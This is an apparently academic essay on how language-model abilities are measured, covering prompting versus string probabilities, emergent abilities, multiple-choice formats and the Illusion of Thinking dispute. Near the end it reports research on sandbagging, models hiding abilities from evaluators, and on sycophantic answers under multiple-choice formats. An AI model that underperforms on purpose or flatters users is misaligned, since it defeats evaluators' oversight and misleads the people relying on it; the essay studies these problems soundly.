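The largest model in the 2024 experiments had 70 billion parameters. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) tested 21 open models with up to 405 billion parameters, using 1,048 minimal pairs and eight prompts. Direct measurement was more accurate for models below 70 billion parameters, while prompting was more accurate for models of 70 billion or more. The interaction between size and method was highly significant (β = 0.22, p < .0001). They estimated that each doubling in size raised the odds of a correct answer by about 17% more under prompting than under direct measurement.

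Accuracy under direct measurement was similar at all sizes, so the change was in the prompted scores. This fits Hu and Frank's account well, at least up to the point where the two scores meet. Instruction training may explain some of the change, because the models that Song's group tested only in base form had 7 or 13 billion parameters, while those tested only in instruction-trained form had 70 or 123 billion.

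Although both methods were accurate, they often disagreed about which pairs a model got right. Song and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two methods agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. They found a low value, about 0.25. If two methods were each right 90% of the time, they would agree on 82% of items even if their errors were unrelated, and a kappa of 0.25 would raise this only to about 86%.

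Song and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether a model's answers about language draw on its own string probabilities. If they do, the answers should match the model's own probabilities better than those of another model. Because any model resembles itself more than it resembles others, the researchers controlled for how similar the models were, and included versions of OLMo-2 that differed only in the random seed used in training. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than similarity alone would predict. A second experiment, on choosing the next word, gave the same result. The researchers call this a null result and accept that other models or settings might show introspection.

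In the largest models, the prompted answers were better than the models' own predictions, and there was no sign that they came from the models' string probabilities. This is hard to square with the idea of a demand gap, because if answering a prompt only meant understanding the question and reporting the model's own prediction, the answer could hardly be better than that prediction. If the answers come from somewhere else, the two scores don't measure the same ability with and without an added demand, and subtracting one from the other doesn't isolate the effect of asking the question.

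Direct measurement can also impose demands. Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, tested 17 instruction-trained models on sentences whose truth or suitability depends on which word is stressed. Suppose Mary gave one book to her teacher, another to a friend, and nothing else to anyone. Then "Mary only gave her teacher a BOOK" is true, but with the stress on "teacher" it is false. Direct measurement beat chance in every model, and it beat prompting in the small ones. But in the larger Gemma 4 models, a prompt that showed both sentences and asked for the better one did far better than direct measurement, reaching 95% in the model with 31 billion parameters. Prompting can therefore overtake direct measurement in models with fewer than 70 billion parameters.

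Pasternak suspected that models rarely write capitals or bold type for emphasis unless the text already contains some, which would make comparisons of string probabilities less reliable. When the emphasis is within a question, the model only has to read it. To test this, he replaced the usual markers with random strings of symbols, which a model is even less likely to write. Accuracy fell more under direct measurement than with the two-sentence prompts, and the number of cases in which such a prompt did significantly better rose from five to twelve. So for these sentences, direct measurement adds the auxiliary demand that the sentence be in a style the model would produce.

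The same effect can appear with ordinary sentences. Ide and colleagues found that the "Yes" method beat plain string probability on BLiMP in five of six models, by nearly nine percentage points in Qwen2. String probability also became more accurate when a line such as "The following sentence is grammatically acceptable" came before the test sentence, rising from 80% to 84% in the base model Llama-3.

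Direct measurement can underestimate competence even in small base models, for which it had looked like the fairest test. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) fitted linear probes to six base models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, using ordinary sentences and copies damaged by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. On BLiMP, the probes identified the grammatical sentence in a pair more often than string probabilities did, although string probabilities were more accurate on Dutch pairs.

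## What failures and sudden gains show about ability

Hu and Frank found that the demand gap tends to shrink as models grow, so a demanding test can make an ability seem to appear only in large models. Researchers have reported many abilities that seem to appear this way. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On their graphs, scores stay near chance up to some scale and then rise well above chance.

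One of Wei and colleagues' examples is MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions on 57 subjects. Models with roughly 10 billion parameters, trained with about 10²² FLOPs (basic arithmetic operations), did no better than guessing. Models trained with 30 to 50 times as much computation did far better. The researchers concluded that nobody could have predicted such gains by extrapolating from small models.

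Their definition is about abilities, but the graphs show scores. A score can jump for at least three reasons:

- the scoring rule hides gradual progress
- the test makes a demand that only larger models can meet
- larger models have learned something that smaller ones haven't

These can also combine in a single test.

### All-or-nothing scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, blamed the scoring rule. Suppose a model gets each token of an answer right with probability p, and the answer has L tokens. If errors are independent, the chance of a fully correct answer is:

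accuracy = pᴸ

For a five-token answer, a per-token accuracy of .5 gives a whole-answer accuracy of .03, .7 gives .17 and .9 gives .59. Per-token accuracy rises in equal steps, but the score rises by 14 points and then 42. A weaker model with a per-token accuracy of .2 would get about three answers in ten thousand right, so it would almost certainly score zero on a test of a hundred questions.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3 family on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy jumped as the models got larger, but the number of wrong tokens in the same outputs fell smoothly. With more test questions, even the smallest model turned out to be above chance.

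They also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% of its claimed emergent abilities appeared under one of two scoring rules. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only if the model gives the right option the highest probability. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often testers used other rules. LaMDA, a Google model family, provides better evidence. Its sudden gains disappeared when the researchers switched to the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the model's probabilities.

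Wei and colleagues had already accepted that exact matching could hide gradual progress, but they pointed out that scores also jump on classification tasks, where errors don't compound over a long answer. I would add that partial credit measures something different. Someone who needs a sum needs every digit to be right, and a model that gets three out of five right still can't add reliably.

### Answer letters and cloze scoring

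Multiple-choice tests show how a task demand can produce a sudden jump in scores. One example is the question "What is Earth's core mainly made of?", with the options basalt, iron, magma and quartz. In the letter format, the prompt lists the options as A to D, and the tester compares the probabilities the model gives to the four letters. In cloze scoring, the prompt contains only the question, and the tester compares the probabilities of the answers themselves, such as "basalt" and "iron", usually with an adjustment for length. The letter format requires the model to connect each letter with its option, in addition to knowing about Earth's core.

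In *OLMES*, a proposed standard for evaluations, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) compared the formats on 15 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, most of the weaker models were near chance with letters but above chance with cloze scoring. The strongest model, Llama3-70B, did better with letters, scoring 93.7% compared with 69.0% with cloze. Scores therefore rose much more steeply with model size when letters were used than when cloze scoring was used.

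The same thing happened during the training of a single model, OLMo-7B-0424. Its MMLU score with letters stayed at chance for about 400 billion tokens, then overtook its cloze score, which had risen above chance much earlier. Gu and colleagues recommend running both formats and reporting the better result. This is fairer to weak models, but a curve across model sizes may then switch from one format to the other partway along.

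Cloze scoring has problems of its own. It can't properly handle an option such as "none of the above", and it penalises a right answer in unusual words. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Models Know Models Best*, found that the better format depends on the task. They tested 22 models without worked examples:

| Test | Letters | Cloze |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 77.8% | 41.5% |
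| MMLU (exam questions) | 63.6% | 40.1% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 34.4% | 70.8% |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 60.3% | 78.0% |

Cloze scoring suits HellaSwag because the models were trained to continue passages. But many science questions ask "which of the following", so a model needs to see the options. Worked examples in the prompt narrowed the differences between formats, but even ten did not always remove the disadvantage of the wrong one. Neither format is less demanding in general, so a tester has to check which is less demanding for each task.

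### Practising the test format

If a format is holding a model back, practice with the format should help. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) tested this with 56 base models in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. On MMLU, models from after November 2023 scored about 7 percentage points higher than older ones trained with the same amount of computation. The difference vanished after the researchers trained every model on the same set of about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks. It was also absent under cloze scoring. The newer models had probably become better at multiple-choice tests rather than more knowledgeable.

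With practice, the older models also rose above chance on MMLU at a smaller scale. Without it, they needed about 10²² FLOPs, the scale of a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters. After 64,000 practice questions, they needed about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, the scale of a Pythia model with 410 million. The relationship between computation and accuracy also became much closer to a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The scoring rule can't fully explain the original jump on MMLU, because the jump remained when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used the Brier score.

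Practice questions could teach some of the subject as well as the format. This is a small concern for MMLU, because the practice set contained only 30 million tokens and cloze scoring gave a smoother curve without any practice. It is a bigger concern for GSM8K, a set of maths word problems on which practice had a similar effect. Its practice set had about 600,000 maths problems, which could plausibly improve a model's maths.

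Whether a model learns the format can also depend on the random values it starts with. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) took a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters, replaced its last attention layer and output layer with random values, and trained it again on news text with 10% MMLU-style questions. They did this 80 times with different random values. Some copies scored near 0% on MMLU because they did not produce valid answers, while others scored 25%, the level of guessing, or more. All 80 copies of a model three times as large scored around or above 25%. A graph with one copy at each size could therefore show a jump or a gentle rise, depending on the copies' random values.

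### Real changes in what models learn

Some thresholds are harder to attribute to the test. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested them throughout training. They compared scores with the pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. On eight of twelve datasets, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and maths word problems in English and Chinese), all three models stayed at chance until their loss reached about 2.2.

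For the two exams, the threshold remained when Du and colleagues measured the probability of the right option instead of accuracy. The Brier score improved earlier, but only while it was still worse than 0.75, the score a model gets by giving each of four options a probability of 25%. A model can improve its Brier score to that point just by becoming less confident in wrong answers. A smooth Brier curve is therefore weak evidence of gradual learning unless the model also does better than guessing.

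The need to answer with a letter could still have caused the thresholds on the exams. Du's group point out that RACE, a reading test with similar multiple-choice prompts, showed no threshold, and suggest that MMLU is just harder. The RACE result is evidence against format alone causing the thresholds. But a model that has only partly learned the format may still manage when the prompt includes an article containing the answer, yet fail when it also has to recall a fact. Given the smoother cloze results, I would not treat the MMLU threshold as the point where models acquire the knowledge.

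Zhao and colleagues provide cleaner evidence from small models trained from scratch. One group learned to turn statements such as "My unicorn does move" into questions such as "Does my unicorn move?" The training examples fitted both a rule that moves the main auxiliary verb and a rule that moves the first one, but the test used sentences for which the two rules give different answers. Most of the 80 six-layer models followed the correct rule almost perfectly, while some scored about 0% because they had learned the other rule. All of them had practised the same task, so their scores differed because of what they had learned.

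In another experiment, models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add 40-digit numbers. Models with one layer never succeeded. Above a minimum size, the chance that a training run would succeed rose gradually, even where the typical score jumped. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that also requires a minimum number of layers, whatever the scoring method.

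*Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) presents the best case against a demand explanation. The researchers trained OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text, into which they inserted two invented tasks. Each example consisted of two arbitrary tokens and a one-token label. In one task, the label depended on which token came first in a hidden order, and in the other it followed from modular addition. Half of the 10,000 possible examples were for training and half for testing. Larger models learned much rarer tasks than smaller ones. The test examples had exactly the same form as the training examples, with no instructions to understand and no new answer format, so an auxiliary demand can't explain why the small models failed.

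Their explanation is that tasks compete for space in the network. In a simplified mathematical version, the value of learning a feature is:

utility = how often the task occurs × how much the feature matters to the task

A network with room for N features ends up with the N most useful ones, so a small network drops the features of rare tasks. When it trains on a rare example, it learns a little, but updates from common text overwrite this before the next one. A larger network has already learned most of what the common text requires, so those updates are weaker and it keeps what it has learned about the rare task. Huang and colleagues found the same pattern in the OLMo models. The larger ones contained more of the features needed for the invented tasks, and updates from ordinary text interfered less.

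The invented tasks are much simpler than an exam, and the largest model was small by current standards. But the result suggests that the demand explanation and the learning explanation may sometimes be the same. Models have to learn from their training text how to answer with letters, and if examples are rare, small models may fail to retain the skill. That would be a real difference in learning, though not in the knowledge that MMLU is supposed to measure.

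### The "Illusion of Thinking" dispute

Similar questions arise when someone cites failures as evidence that even strong models lack an ability. In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study of reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. They tested the models on four puzzles that could be made steadily larger. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Beyond a certain size, the models' accuracy fell to zero. Near that point the models also wrote less working, although they had room for more, and giving them the solution method did not help. The researchers saw this as evidence of basic limits in the models' reasoning.

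Alex Lawsen replied with *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, written with Anthropic's model Claude Opus. Lawsen objected that the models had to list every move, which could exceed their output limit, and noted that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, because six or more pairs can't cross under the rules in a boat that holds three. In preliminary tests, models did well when asked instead for a program that would print the moves. Lawsen later explained that the reply had begun as a joke and contained mistakes.

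The objection about impossible puzzles is correct, and failures on them are not evidence about reasoning. The output limit explains fewer of the failures. A Tower of Hanoi puzzle with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. At roughly ten tokens a move, 15 disks need about 330,000 tokens, far more than the 64,000 available. But ten disks need only about 10,000, and the models were already failing at around that size. All-or-nothing scoring probably contributed, since a model with 99.9% accuracy on each move would complete all 1,023 moves for ten disks only 36% of the time.

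Later tests supported parts of both sides. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela et al., 2025), models allowed to solve the Tower of Hanoi in stages still struggled at around eight disks, but they could handle solvable river crossings with more than 100 pairs. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson et al., 2025) then reported solving a 20-disk tower, with each move chosen by a vote among separate model calls. Each call received the method and the current position, so the surrounding program kept track of the puzzle's state.

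The original models did fail to carry out a long procedure reliably without help. Reliable execution is an auxiliary demand if the test is meant to show whether a model can find the method, but not if it is meant to show whether the model can be trusted with a thousand steps on its own.

### Formats that flatter a model

Lowering task demands too far can let a model succeed without the ability being tested. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that models can often answer questions from popular multiple-choice benchmarks without seeing the question. They can pick the correct answer from the options alone, perhaps because the wrong ones are less plausible or differ in style. The paper proposes hiding the options, letting the model write an answer, and having another model check it against the correct one. This changed the rankings of several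 models.

A format can also change results in different directions for different abilities. In Gringras (2026), *Safety Under Scaffolding*, five models answered 220 questions both with and without listed options:

| Test | With options | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (correct answers) | 85.4% | 76.2% |
| BBQ (answers free of social bias) | 94.3% | 99.2% |
| Sycophancy (answers that don't just agree with the user) | 34% | 53% |

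Multiple-choice options made the models look more knowledgeable but less safe. The models were more sycophantic with options, possibly because the list showed them a flattering answer they might not have written themselves. Removing the options improved Claude Opus 4.6's result on sycophancy by 33 percentage points, but GPT-5.2's by only 3. Some of these differences may come from the marking, because a program extracted the multiple-choice answers while another model judged the open-ended ones.

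Software built around a model can change the format without the tester noticing. Gringras also tested a system that splits a question into parts, sends them to separate copies of the model and combines the replies. The splitting usually removed the answer options, and safety scores fell by 7.3 percentage points on average. Putting the options back recovered 40% to 91% of the loss in four of five models, and none in the fifth. The lower scores are therefore partly an effect of the test format. But a high score with the options in place is weak evidence that a product is safe when users ask it open questions.

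### Negative results on dangerous capabilities

For dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a weapon, the more harmful mistake is to conclude that a model lacks an ability when the test failed to bring it out. Evaluators' efforts to bring out an ability, called "elicitation", can include better prompts, tools, repeated attempts and extra training. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks developers who sign it to use elicitation methods that minimise the risk of underestimating a model, and to at least match the effort that a realistic attacker could make.

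A model might also underperform on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute and elsewhere had one team train models, some of which hid their abilities. A second team could not reliably identify which ones did. However, training on a single correct demonstration restored the sandbagging models' full performance. It sometimes improved the honest models too, which makes it a poor test for deception. That matters less when judging what someone could do by misusing a model, because an attacker may be able to train it as well.

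A negative result is more informative if the model still fails after training on the task, and if it passes an easier task in the same format. Passing the easier task shows that the model can use the tools and give a valid answer. Neither result proves that the ability is absent, since a better method might still find it.

Outside testers often can't add direct measurement of a model's probabilities to these checks. In 2025, Anthropic's public interface did not provide token probabilities, and OpenAI's did not provide them for its reasoning models. Other OpenAI models returned probabilities only for text they had generated, so testers could not use them to compare two sentences of their own choosing. With all these models, testers have to vary the prompts and answer formats instead, or get deeper access from the developer.
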